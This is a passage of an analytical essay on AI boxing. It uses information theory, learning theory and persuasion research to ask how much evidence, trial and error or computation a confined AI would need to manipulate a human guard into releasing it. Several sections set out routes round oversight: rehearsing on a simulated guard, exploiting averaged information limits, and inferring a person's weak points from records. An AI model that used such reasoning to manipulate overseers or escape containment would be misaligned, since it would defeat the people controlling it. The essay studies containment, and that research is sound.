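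The search takes far fewer trials if the system only needs a good message and many are good. If 1% of the million messages work 60% of the time, a random sample of 459 will include at least one of them with 99% probability. Testing each message in the sample 100 times takes about 46,000 trials. Choosing a good message with confidence would take several times that, but still far fewer than 105 million. The density of good messages therefore matters just as much when messages work only some of the time.

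### Guards who remember

These results assume that each message has a fixed success rate and that trials don't affect one another. Those assumptions probably don't hold for a guard who has just heard thirty strange remarks about his brother, since the earlier remarks could change how he responds to the next one.

If the guard remembers his earlier answers, repeating a question may not remove the noise. Gu and Xu assume that each repetition has a fresh chance of getting a wrong answer. They contrast this with a version of the sorting problem in which the searcher can compare each pair of items only once. Earlier researchers showed that no method can then reliably put a long list into exactly the right order, even if errors are rare. A guard who gives the same mistaken answer every time puts the system in a similar position, because asking again gives it no new information.

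A suspicious guard may also end the search. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after each failed attempt there is a 10% chance that he reports the system and it gets no more. If 1% of messages work, the chance that one succeeds before this happens is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1),

or about 9%. The system gets about nine attempts on average, so it makes little difference that a hundred would probably have been enough. If only one message in 1,048,576 works, its chance falls to about one in 105,000. In both cases the chance of success is roughly p0 multiplied by the number of attempts the guard puts up with.

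Other differences between people and coins could help the system. A tired guard may stop listening, but he may also give in to the tenth request after refusing nine, so success rates could rise with repetition. Attempts can also look like ordinary conversation, so a failed one might not arouse suspicion. And people's replies usually reveal more than whether a message worked. A guard who keeps the door shut but asks "Why do you keep bringing up my brother?" reveals which topic gets a reaction. *What does it mean that an experiment is high bit?* (Mayer, 2022) makes a similar point about scientific experiments, where the experimenter can learn more from the observations than the answer to the original question.

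The system could avoid the guard's suspicion by trying its messages on other people. If each volunteer hears only one message, the trials are close to independent. But they measure a message's average effect on volunteers, which takes many people to estimate and may not show whether the message would work on the guard. If "your brother forgave you" persuades one person in a million, it will almost certainly fail in a test on a thousand volunteers, even though it would persuade this guard to open the door.

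The mathematical assumptions fit best when the stand-in for the guard is a program. The system can reset the simulated guard after every failure, so the guard never remembers earlier attempts, tires or becomes suspicious, and only computation limits the number of trials. But a message that works on the simulation will work on the real guard only if the two respond alike.

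## How far does evidence about the target shorten the search?

A working simulation of the guard would be extremely informative evidence. Most evidence about a person is less informative, such as his rough age, a few lines he once wrote, or the fact that he has a brother. If each bit of evidence could add at most a fixed amount to a system's influence over him, overseers could work out how much information to withhold from the system. A theorem from control theory seems to offer this kind of guarantee.

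### What a controller gains by looking

A coin lies under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails. Someone who wants it to show heads may turn it over or leave it alone. If she can't look first, neither choice helps, because a turned coin is just as likely to show tails. If she looks, one bit of evidence lets her make sure the coin shows heads, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give this example with a binary digit in place of the coin, and prove a general limit. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer, while a *closed-loop* controller observes it first, like a thermostat. Their theorem is

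entropy removed by a controller that observes ≤ most entropy removable without observing + bits observed.

The bits a controller observes are the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action. Each bit lets the controller lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than a controller that observes nothing could.

In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof. Applied to the coin, it starts by sorting the occasions into groups according to what the controller did. Whenever she turned the coin, she did the same thing as a blindfolded person who turns every coin. Looking only let her match each action to the coins it suited. Within each group, she therefore can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller could. Any further advantage comes from the sorting, which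 can't remove more uncertainty than the information she had.

The proof works only if "the best blind controller" means the best one for any starting distribution, including one in which every coin shows tails.

A bit of information can also help by much less than one bit. *Proof Explained*, a commentary on the theorem, describes a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits and a player enters a string of her own. The computer outputs five zeros if the strings match and the string it picked if they don't. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible, and she may see some of the computer's digits before she chooses. Suppose she fills in a 1 for every digit she hasn't seen.

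| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 bits |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 bits |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 bits |
| 5 | certain | 0 bits |

The first digit lowers the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, and the last lowers it by 2.83 bits. The theorem still holds because it limits only the total reduction. The best blind player can remove one bit from a favorable starting distribution, so a player who sees all five digits may remove up to six bits, and this player removes five. Each digit exactly doubles the chance of a match.

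### A password and a million bits

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization. He used "optimization" to mean how well the system can steer the outcome towards a randomly chosen goal, measured by how many bits of the goal someone could read off from the outcome.

He then found a counterexample. Suppose a channel can carry a message of a million bits, but only if the sender also enters the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per attempt. A sender who has observed the password can transmit all million bits, so observing 50 bits increases the amount transmitted by almost a million bits.

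dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, points out that real locks work the same way. Someone who learns the combination of a safe can do far more than the size of the combination would suggest, because the world is already set up to respond to it. The writer also shows that a lock need not break the laws of physics. In a model world made of bits, where every step can be run backwards, a simple lock takes three elementary operations and uses up two specially prepared bits. The total entropy never changes.

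A guard with a key also responds to a small input in a way that was arranged beforehand. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem may rule out this kind of leverage, or it may be about a different quantity.

Suppose a vault contains a million random bits, and anyone who enters the 50-bit password can set them all to zero. An informed controller, who has seen the password, removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind controller, who has to guess, removes almost none. But the theorem compares the informed controller with the most that a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution. That is also a million bits, because in one of those distributions the password is always the string that the blind controller enters. The theorem therefore sets the limit at 1,000,050 bits, which the informed controller doesn't exceed. *Proof Explained* stresses that the more natural version, in which both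 controllers face the same starting distribution, is false.

The two results also measure different kinds of control. Entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, whereas Wentworth asked how freely a system can choose the outcome. A thermostat that always brings a room to 20 degrees may remove a lot of uncertainty about the temperature, but it can't choose a different temperature. By contrast, a dial with 1,024 settings gives its user ten bits of choice.

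Neither quantity measures the chance that a guard opens a door. Entropy is zero whether the door is certain to stay shut or certain to open. A system that learned how to turn the first case into the second would have done what the overseers feared without removing any entropy.

### The case for keeping a system ignorant

Advocates of input limits base an argument on Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. They assume that the confined system draws every possible conclusion from the information it has, which can come only from its designers and its sensors. They argue that escape requires some minimum amount of information about the outside world, so a system kept below that amount can't escape, however intelligent it is.

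They admit the limit would be hard to enforce. A low-resolution camera meant only to receive instructions might also pick up vibrations from nearby voices or interference from magnetic fields, and a sufficiently capable system could extract information from either.

They answer the password example by arguing that a password is useful only to someone who can make use of the access it gives. A sender who gets into the million-bit channel still has to decide what to send. If the message must be working instructions for a particular factory, the sender needs facts about the factory, and the input limit can keep those out too. At any moment, the system can use only the password and what it already knew.

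This is a good answer when success requires a long message with the right contents. But a single accepted message may be enough, since the guard, once persuaded, can open the door without further help from the system. If it gets out as a result, the input limit no longer applies, and the system can collect whatever information its later plans require.

The minimum amount of information needed for escape is zero bits, because a system with no evidence about the guard might say the right thing by luck. There is still an exact limit on how much a given amount of evidence can raise the chance of success, and overseers can ask what it is.

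### The most that k bits can do

Suppose a system whose blind success probability is p0 receives k bits of evidence, such as the answers to k yes-or-no questions about the guard. The evidence has at most 2^k possible values, so however the system uses it, its chance of success with one message is at most 2^k times p0.

The proof imagines a blind system that pretends to have the evidence. With three bits, the informed system might receive any of eight reports about the guard. The blind system picks one of the eight at random and sends whatever the informed system would send after reading that report. One time in eight it picks the true report, and on those occasions it succeeds exactly as often as the informed system does. Its overall chance is therefore at least an eighth of the informed system's. But no blind system can do better than p0, so if p_k is the informed system's chance of success,

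p0 ≥ p_k / 2^k, and therefore p_k ≤ 2^k × p0.

The argument makes no assumptions about how people respond to messages, how intelligent the system is, or how long its messages are. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because the five-digit game reaches it in every row. The chance of a match starts at 1 in 32 and doubles each time the player sees another digit.

What the bound means for safety depends almost entirely on p0.

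| Bits of evidence | Highest possible chance if p0 = 2^−50 | Highest possible chance if p0 = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10^15 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^14 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^13 | 64% |
| 7 | 1 in 8.8 × 10^12 | no limit |
| 30 | 1 in 1,048,576 | no limit |
| 50 | no limit | no limit |

If p0 is 2^−50, as it is for someone guessing a 50-bit password, a system with 30 bits of evidence still has only about a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the guard tolerates a thousand messages and reveals only whether each one worked, the total chance is at most a thousand times as large, which is still only about 0.1%. Anything more that his reactions reveal counts as further evidence.

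If p0 is 1%, the bound no longer limits the system's chance of success after seven bits of evidence, and two typed characters can carry more than that. Those bits might still be useless to the system if, for example, they gave only the guard's month of birth and shoe size. But overseers would need some reason other than the bound to think that the evidence was harmless.

The value of p0 depends on what the system knows about people in general. Chalmers's sealed AI would have to find a sentence in a language it had never seen, so its p0 might be extremely small. A system trained on human writing has already seen many sentences that moved people, so its p0 could be much higher even if the designers never tell it anything about this guard. The designers can't combine an estimate of p0 for the first system with a count of the bits they give the second. They have to include everything the system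 learned in training in either p0 or k.

A version of Wentworth's conjecture still follows from the bound. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an outcome scores the negative base-two logarithm of the chance of doing at least as well by default. An outcome scores two bits if that chance is one in four. With the best blind system as the default, getting the guard to open the door scores 50 bits if p0 is 2^−50, and 6.6 bits if p0 is 1%. A system that is certain to succeed needs 2^k × p0 to be at least 1, so it must have at least as many bits of evidence as the outcome scores.

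By this measure, the password gives no extra leverage. A blind sender who knows what it wants to say has a 1 in 2^50 chance of getting it through the channel, so success scores 50 bits, the same number the password supplies.

Readers who commented on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that choosing the default is most of the problem. One noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same result gets very different scores in the two places. The objection also applies to guards, because the same manipulation might score three bits against a gullible guard and forty against a suspicious one. Overseers who don't know which guard they have can't say how much evidence is safe.

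### Averages are not caps

The bound depends on how many different reports the system could have received. Limiting mutual information instead gives a far weaker bound, because mutual information is an average.

Suppose a 50-bit password protects a door, and a procedure always reveals the first 30 bits to the system. The mutual information is 30 bits, and the system's chance of guessing the rest is about one in a million. Suppose instead that the procedure reveals the whole password 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. The mutual information is again 30 bits, since 60% of 50 is 30, but the system now gets through the door at least 60% of the time.

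This doesn't contradict the bound. In the second procedure the system might receive any of 2^50 passwords or a blank, so k is slightly more than 50, and the bound allows a success probability of up to 1. For a designer, an average of 30 bits is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a maximum of 30 bits. An accidental leak is likely to look more like the second procedure, with nothing getting in for months until the guard's diary is left in the training data.

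### The least evidence that could be enough

Under the bound, the system needs at least log2(1/p0) bits of evidence for success to be certain. If for every possible guard there is an effective message of K bits, the system needs at most K bits of ideal evidence, because someone who knew the guard perfectly could give it that message.

For the plumber's telephone number, both figures are 33 bits. They can differ widely when many messages work. If messages are 20 bits long and 1% of them work on any given guard, making success certain takes at least 7 bits of evidence, and 20 bits of ideal evidence are always enough.

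The length of a message therefore matters to an input limit. A short message may be very hard to find without evidence about the target, but the evidence needed to identify it can be just as short. An informant who understands the guard's quarrel with his brother can pass on the ten bits that pick out "your brother forgave you", so the system doesn't have to learn about the quarrel.

Evidence rarely arrives in this form. A file of the guard's letters might contain millions of bits, with the ten useful ones scattered among others that are nearly all irrelevant to the door. A designer who counts every bit will greatly overestimate how much the system has learned about what persuades him, but that error is on the safe side. Removing the letters that look revealing and assuming that the rest contain no useful information would be much more dangerous, since a system might infer the quarrel from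 the month in which the guard stopped mentioning his brother. Making that inference takes computation as well as evidence.

### Learning the judge's threshold

In persuasion games, a small amount of evidence about the target can matter even when the target reasons perfectly. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions per hundred defendants because each "guilty" report leaves the judge believing the defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, exactly her threshold for convicting. If he has misjudged her and the threshold is really 0.51, every "guilty" report leaves her just short of it, and she acquits all hundred.

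If he designs the investigation for a threshold of 0.51, he gets about 59 convictions whether the true threshold is 0.50 or 0.51. Aiming 0.01 too low would lose him every conviction, while aiming 0.01 too high would lose him about one. A persuader who knows roughly where the threshold lies should therefore aim a little high.

If he has no idea where the judge's threshold lies, playing safe loses him many more convictions. Only a report that never calls an innocent defendant guilty is certain to persuade a judge with any threshold up to 1, and it gets him 30 convictions. Suppose he can ask yes-or-no questions about the judge beforehand, such as "Would she convict at 0.5?", and the answers are always right. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold could lie. If the true threshold is 0.5 and he aims at the top of the remaining range, he gets at least the following results.

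| Answers received | Width of the remaining range | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 40 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 48 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 56.5 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 59.1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 59.9 |

Ten bits of evidence locate the threshold to within one part in 1,024, which gives him nearly all the benefit of perfect knowledge. Most of that benefit comes from the first five bits.

In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study a general version of this problem. A sender wants a receiver to take some action, such as buying a product, but doesn't know how sceptical the receiver is. Before committing to a way of reporting, the sender can query a simulation of the receiver up to K times. Each query describes a way of reporting and one message that might result, and the simulation returns what the receiver would do. Their examples are a start-up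 that tries its pitch on small investors before approaching a large one, and a company that predicts its customers' behaviour with a machine-learning model.

The main assumption is that receivers can be ranked from most to least sceptical. Anything that persuades a more sceptical receiver also persuades a less sceptical one. Each query therefore shows whether the receiver is above or below some point in the ranking, and K queries can separate receivers into at most 2^K groups, as in twenty questions.

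An example with five types of receiver illustrates the value of a query. If the receivers are deciding whether to buy a product that is either good or bad, all five types buy if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, but their private information gives them different starting beliefs.

| Initial belief that the product is good | Share of customers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 30% | 39% |
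| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% |

The seller designs a test that good products always pass and bad ones sometimes pass. To persuade customers who are more sceptical, the seller has to let fewer bad products pass, so every customer sees fewer positive results. With no queries, the seller does best by designing the test for customers who start with a 20% belief that the product is good and giving up on those who start at 10%. On average, about 40% of customers then buy. One query that separates the three most optimistic types from the other two lets the seller use a different test for each group, which raises the share who buy to 48%. A seller who knew every customer's type would reach 56%, so in this example a single bit provides about half the benefit of complete knowledge.

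Harris and colleagues show that a sender with two queries and four possible types of receiver should first separate the two most sceptical types from the other two, even if a different query would bring a larger immediate gain, because only that split lets the second query identify the type exactly. They also show that learning about the queries, which simulate the receiver, gives her no reason to act differently, because she can see how the final report works and responds rationally to it.

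That last result would probably not hold for manipulation. A guard who learned that a system had rehearsed on a copy of him might stop listening. The ranking may not hold either, since one guard might give in to flattery and resist pity while another does the reverse. When receivers can't be ranked in a single order, a query no longer splits them at one point. Harris and colleagues prove that planning the best queries becomes NP-hard once the sender can ask more general kinds of question, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

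In other models, the sender learns while persuading. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, consider a sender who repeatedly advises a receiver without knowing how often each state of the world occurs, as if the prosecutor didn't know what share of defendants were guilty. Their method keeps a set of all the frequencies that still seem plausible and always chooses a report that would be persuasive under every one of them. This gives the sender a safety margin like the prosecutor's. As evidence accumulates, the set shrinks and the sender needs a smaller margin. Zu, Iyer and Xu measure the sender's total loss compared with a sender who knew the frequencies from the start, and show that no method could make this loss grow much more slowly over time.

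Lin and Li (2024), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, study persuasion over many rounds in a setting that Harris and colleagues describe as very similar to a repeated version of their own. Lin and Li's guarantee depends on the number of rounds, because when a sender learns from real encounters, its early mistakes count against it. A sender who can query a simulation first makes those mistakes in the simulation, where they don't affect its results with the real target.

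Whether an input limit restricts those queries depends on where the simulation runs. If it runs outside the box and the system receives ten yes-or-no answers, overseers can count ten bits of evidence. If the system has learned enough about people to run the simulation itself, it can make any number of queries without new information entering the box. The evidence entered when the system acquired the simulation, so overseers can now limit only the computation.

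## Can limits on computation prevent discovery when the evidence is sufficient?

If overseers can limit only a system's computation, and the system already has the evidence it needs, their safety depends on the remaining work being too much for it. Breaking a cipher can take that much work. Suppose a cipher uses a secret 128-bit key to encrypt text in 128-bit blocks, and an eavesdropper has two blocks of text and their encrypted versions. A particular wrong key has about a 2^−256 chance of matching both. There are only 2^128 keys, so the chance that any wrong key matches both is about 2^−128, and her evidence is almost certainly enough to identify the right one. But she may have to try every key to find it. At a billion billion keys a second, that would take about eleven trillion years, and nobody has published a much faster method for a well-designed cipher.

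In terms of mutual information, the eavesdropper already has all 128 bits of the key. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, calls having information but being unable to compute with it "the irony of inscrutability". If manipulating a guard were like breaking a cipher, a system could have complete information about him and still fail to find the words that would make him open the door.

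### Learning a rule from examples

A similar gap can appear when a system learns from records of what a guard did. Suppose each record contains a message and whether the guard agreed to it, and the system looks for a rule such as "he agrees whenever a message mentions his brother". Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a method that quickly finds a nearly shortest rule fitting the examples also learns quickly to predict new ones. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, gives a short proof that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the rule.

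Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of messages. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are 2^k rules of k bits, so the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most 2^k × (1 − ε)^m. To bring this down to δ, it is enough to have

m = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The table sets both ε and δ to 1%. With that many examples, the learner can be 99% confident that any rule that fits them all is right about at least 99% of messages.

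| Length of rule | Examples that are enough | Possible rules | Time to check them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,850 | 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 bits | 3,230 | 1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 100 bits | 7,390 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Each extra bit in a rule's description doubles the number of possible rules and adds about 69 to the number of examples needed to learn one. A few thousand records can therefore contain enough evidence to learn a rule that no computer could find by checking every possibility.

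Some rules can be found without an exhaustive search. Suppose the guard agrees only if a message meets certain conditions, such as mentioning his brother and not mentioning his job. If he might require, forbid or ignore each of 20 features, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. The learner can start with a list of all 40 conditions (each feature present, and each feature absent). Whenever the guard agrees to a message, the learner crosses off the conditions that the message didn't meet. By the formula, about 2,660 examples are enough, and the learner has to read them only once. The remaining conditions may include some unnecessary ones. Kearns and Vazirani note in their chapter that finding the shortest rule that fits the data is often computationally hard, but a manipulator doesn't need the shortest rule.

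The formula is also a limited guide to people. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* points out that these results assume noiseless, independent examples from a single distribution. A guard who remembers earlier messages, or whose answers depend on his mood, doesn't fit those assumptions. Being right about 99% of messages may also be of little use. If only one message in a million works, the rule "he never agrees" is almost always right but misses that message. To find it, a learner needs an error rate below one in a million, and for 20-bit rules the formula then gives about 18 million random examples.

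### Finding a hidden group

In the *planted clique* problem, a search can still require a lot of computation even though researchers have found methods much better than checking every candidate group. In a crowd of n people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone then secretly picks k of them and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find these k people from a list of who knows whom.

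Even without the introductions, the largest group of mutual acquaintances would have about 2 log2(n) members. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that exhaustive search can find a hidden group somewhat larger than this, but that all known fast methods need a group of roughly √n people. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

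For a crowd of 1,048,576 people, 2 log2(n) is 40 and √n is 1,024. The chance that coin tosses alone would produce a group of 100 is less than one in 10^1,000, so the list leaves practically no doubt about who belongs to a hidden group of that size. No known fast method works for groups this small in large crowds.

Counting acquaintances shows why √n matters. Each person knows about half the crowd, with a typical variation of 512 people either way. Members of a hidden group of 100 each know about 50 extra people, too few to stand out against that variation. If the group had 5,000 members, each would know about 2,500 extra people, and the counts alone would nearly identify them.

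Better methods combine many weak clues of this kind. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes an earlier method that quickly finds groups as small as 0.61√n, or about 620 people in this crowd. One of the paper's own methods finds groups as small as about 0.33√n, or 340 people, and its running time depends on how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

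A searcher who had already identified a few members of the group could do much better by ruling out everyone who didn't know all of them. Each identified member would halve the number of outsiders without removing anyone in the group. With six members identified from a group of 100, about 16,400 outsiders would be left, along with the other 94 members. The earlier method needs a group of about 78 in a crowd of that size, so it should find the 94 if its formula for very large crowds holds here.

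Naming those six people takes at most 120 bits of evidence. Without that evidence, the searcher can guess six people at random, run the method and repeat until it succeeds. This takes about 1.5 × 10^24 guesses on average, so a few names can replace an enormous amount of computation. Kunisky and Mao's method should need only four known members, which lowers the average to about 1.3 × 10^16 guesses. Each guess takes more work, but the better method can still greatly reduce the total computation.

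According to Wein, researchers lack the tools to prove that finding small hidden groups must be slow, but they can prove that whole families of methods fail. One family uses low-degree polynomials, which include counts of small patterns such as triangles of mutual acquaintances. This family covers most of the best known techniques for problems like this, so its failure is good evidence that the problem is hard, though Wein warns against overconfidence.

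### Program length plus running time

Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, not its running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, defines what is now known as Kt. In bits, it is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log2 of the running time of p),

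where p can be any program that prints x. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a value of 30. Doubling the running time adds one bit, the same as making the program one bit longer.

This exchange rate comes from Levin's search. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how the search runs all programs side by side, giving a program of length l a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after the search has run for about 2^l × t steps in total. The base-two logarithm of that total is l + log2(t), so Kt(x) is the logarithm of the time the search takes to produce x, leaving out the time spent checking answers.

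For any problem whose solutions are quick to check, Levin shows that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is as fast as any method, up to a constant factor. That factor can be huge in practice, and *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, says it makes the method unusable in its basic form.

Kt also has a conditional version, in which the program can read some background data. By Shannon's upper estimate, a system with a good predictor of English needs about 65 bits to pick out the fifty-character sentence about the guard's brother. If the predictor takes 2^30 steps (about a billion) to turn those bits into text, the conditional Kt is about 65 + 30 = 95, plus a little for a program to run the predictor. Spelling out the sentence without knowing English takes at least 238 bits. Background knowledge therefore lowers Kt only if it is quick enough to use.

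But Kt doesn't count evidence or trials. Any ten-digit telephone number has a Kt of little more than 33, because a short program can print it. A computer could list all ten billion numbers in seconds, but someone looking for a plumber's number would still have to call them to find it. Levin's search requires a quick way to check each answer. The eavesdropper has one, because she can check a key against her two blocks of text. A system looking for a manipulative message doesn't. The message "your brother forgave you" has the same Kt whether or not the guard has a brother. To find out whether it would work, the system has to try it on the guard, which is a trial, or on a model of him, which takes evidence to build. The conditional version of Kt takes that evidence as given.

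Bennett's *logical depth* measures computation alone. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives his definition as the time needed to generate an object using a program at most b bits longer than its shortest description. The b-bit allowance keeps the measured depth from depending on a slow program that is only slightly shorter than a much faster one.

A row of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop can print it quickly. A million random digits are shallow too, since no program is much shorter than one that just contains the digits. Bennett suggests in *Complexity in the Universe* that the second million digits of pi may be deep, because the known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that they are deep.

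By this definition, a short message is always shallow once b is large enough to allow a program that prints the text. Even if a system had to search for a century to find "your brother forgave you", printing the sentence would take almost no time. A working model of the guard is more likely to be deep, since he is the product of evolution and a long personal history. Bennett argues that a quick process has only a small probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. If so, a system that knew only the laws of physics might need an enormous amount of computation to model a person. But records of human behaviour contain results of evolution and personal history, so a system that has them may not have to repeat that computation.

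### Limiting what a system works out about people

One proposal for containing a powerful AI system is to let it reason extensively about its task while preventing it from predicting how its overseers will react. In a simple version, the system proposes cures for cancer to a person, who approves or rejects them. Before running any computation, the system needs permission from a separate program, the predictor, which estimates how much the result would improve its own forecasts of the person's responses. If the improvement would be too large, the predictor blocks the computation. Otherwise the system runs it and stores the result.

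The proposal limits *logical information*, meaning information about answers that the known facts determine but nobody has worked out. The eavesdropper lacks logical information about the key. Mutual information doesn't measure what she lacks, because her evidence already determines the key.

The hope is that the overseers could then let the system reason freely about chemistry without giving it the means to manipulate the person. The argument assumes that the predictor is at least as good as the system at drawing conclusions from the store. If the system could use the store to model the person well enough to find a manipulative plan, the predictor could use it to forecast his responses well too. But the overseers approve a result only if the predictor's forecasts remain poor, so the system can't have such a model. This is guaranteed only if the predictor is at least as good as the system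 with any store of results the system might build up.

Even with such a predictor, the overseers would struggle to measure what information the system has, because a great deal of computation can make up for very little data. A system with enormous computing power might talk to a programmer for a while, then search through possible programmers until it found one who would have said the same things. Limiting its observations wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

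The data processing inequality still applies: computation cannot add information that the evidence lacks. Levin compares processing uninformative data to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. If many different guards would have said the same things in conversation, the system cannot work out which of them it is facing, however long it computes. It can still look for a message that would work on most of them. The earlier bound of 2^k × p0 on the chance of success with k bits of evidence holds regardless of computing power.

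Data can also replace computation. With enough records of human behaviour, a simple learning method might find what influences people without ever computing anything that amounts to a detailed model of a person. The learner that crossed conditions off a list did something like this. Observations can also supply logical information, since a system that reads a computer's output gets the result without doing the calculation. Overseers therefore have to count data and computation together, because a limit on one can be far too loose if the other is plentiful.

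When the predictor refuses a computation, the refusal itself reveals that the result would have been informative about the person, so each verdict can give the system up to one bit. If the predictor can already forecast exactly how the person will respond, no result can improve its forecasts, so it would approve every computation, including those that give the system a great deal of information.

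The overseers also have to choose which uncertainty to protect. Suppose the person answers yes or no and then gives reasons, and there are 100 bits of uncertainty about the reasons. A system could learn exactly when he will say yes, which is the part of the answer that matters most, while the total uncertainty falls by only about 1%.

The most serious difficulty is that a system also learns what people want by doing useful work. Suppose a person would approve one plan in 1,048,576. A system that finds a plan he will approve has gained 20 bits of information about his responses, whether he approves it because it cures cancer or because it fools him. A limit below 20 bits would therefore also prevent the system from finding the cure, and overseers who allow 20 bits need another way to distinguish a real cure from a convincing fake.

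### Is manipulation hard to compute?

All of this assumes that manipulating someone takes a lot of computation. If it takes very little, a limit that leaves a system able to do useful work may also leave it able to manipulate people. Nobody seems to have proved that manipulation is computationally hard, and it isn't obvious how to state such a theorem. Results about hidden groups describe how the required computation grows with the size of the crowd, but a guard is one person. A theorem about manipulation would have to cover a series of increasingly complicated imagined guards, and we might learn little from it about a real one.

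Some ways of influencing a guard are as hard to find as the key to a cipher. Suppose he has orders to open the door to anyone who types the eavesdropper's 128-bit key. Finding the key might take trillions of years, even if the system has enough evidence to determine it. But he might also open the door because he thinks his brother is waiting outside. A limit on computation can keep the door shut only if every way of persuading him is hard to find, and making one way hard to find doesn't make the others harder.

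Finding a manipulative message could also be hard for natural reasons. If a person's reactions depend on how many traits interact, knowing the effect of each trait separately may not help much. The evidence might then determine which message would work, as the list of acquaintances determines the hidden group, but finding that message might still require an enormous search.

Confidence tricksters can deceive strangers in an afternoon. That puts an upper limit on how much new computation it takes to manipulate people like their victims, though tricksters also draw on years of experience and on brains that evolved to deal with other people. A guard who expects manipulation may be much harder to deceive, but an attacker is still likely to learn more from his reactions than from failed attempts to guess a cipher's key. Cipher designers try to make a nearly correct key as unhelpful as a random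 one, whereas a person often shows interest or discomfort when a message comes close to working. Many different messages may also work on the guard, and the search needs to find only one.

Wein suggests another reason manipulation might be easier than finding a hidden group. Gaps between what the evidence determines and what fast methods can find are common when the number of unknowns grows with the data, but they tend not to appear when there are many samples from one fixed distribution. If a fixed set of traits explains most of how people respond to messages, a system with records of millions of people may be in the second situation. But if the guard's response depends on quirks that few others share, more records of other people may not help much.

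These arguments suggest that finding messages that influence many people is probably not computationally hard for a system with plenty of human data. They are weaker when the target is one well-trained guard whom the system knows little about, but in that case the lack of evidence may protect him more than any limit on computation does.

Limiting computation also gives up the main attraction of information-theoretic boxing, a guarantee that holds however intelligent the system is. Overseers can cap the number of steps a system runs, but they can't be sure how much it could find in that many steps. In the example of the hidden group of 100, Kunisky and Mao's method reduced the number of random guesses by a factor of about a hundred million, on a problem that researchers had studied for decades. A more intelligent system might find a better method, but no method lets it choose among more than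 32 messages under a 5-bit output limit.

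## How many people must be tested to find a persuasive message?

The guards in the examples so far and their weaknesses are invented. Experiments on real people give some idea of how many trials it takes to find a short message that works.

*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) reports a *megastudy*, a field experiment that tests many approaches at once. In the autumn of 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients in the United States to 23 groups. One group got no message, and each of the others got a different text reminder to get a flu shot. The researchers then counted how many patients got a flu shot at Walmart over the next three months.

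The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies* summarizes the results of a test of 22 text reminders to get a flu shot. One reminder included a joke about the flu, another said "More Americans are getting the flu shot than ever", and another asked patients to text back a promise. Of the patients who got no message, 29.4% had a flu shot. All 22 reminders raised that rate, by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the best raised it by 2.9 points. The best reminder's first text began "It's flu season & you can get a flu shot at Walmart", and the second, sent three days later, included "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart."

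Picking this reminder from the list of 22 takes log2(22), or about 4.5 bits. To find out which to pick, the researchers ran nearly 690,000 trials, one per person, and waited three months for the results.

### Why it took so many

Most patients did what they would have done anyway. About 31 of every hundred who got a typical reminder had a flu shot, and about 29 would have had one without it, so a single patient's decision is very weak evidence. Even if the researchers had already known that 29.4% of patients would get a shot without a reminder, each decision would have given them at most about 0.00034 bits of information about whether a reminder had the typical effect or none.

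A standard formula gives the number of people needed to compare two groups. If the true rates are p1 and p2, each group needs about

7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

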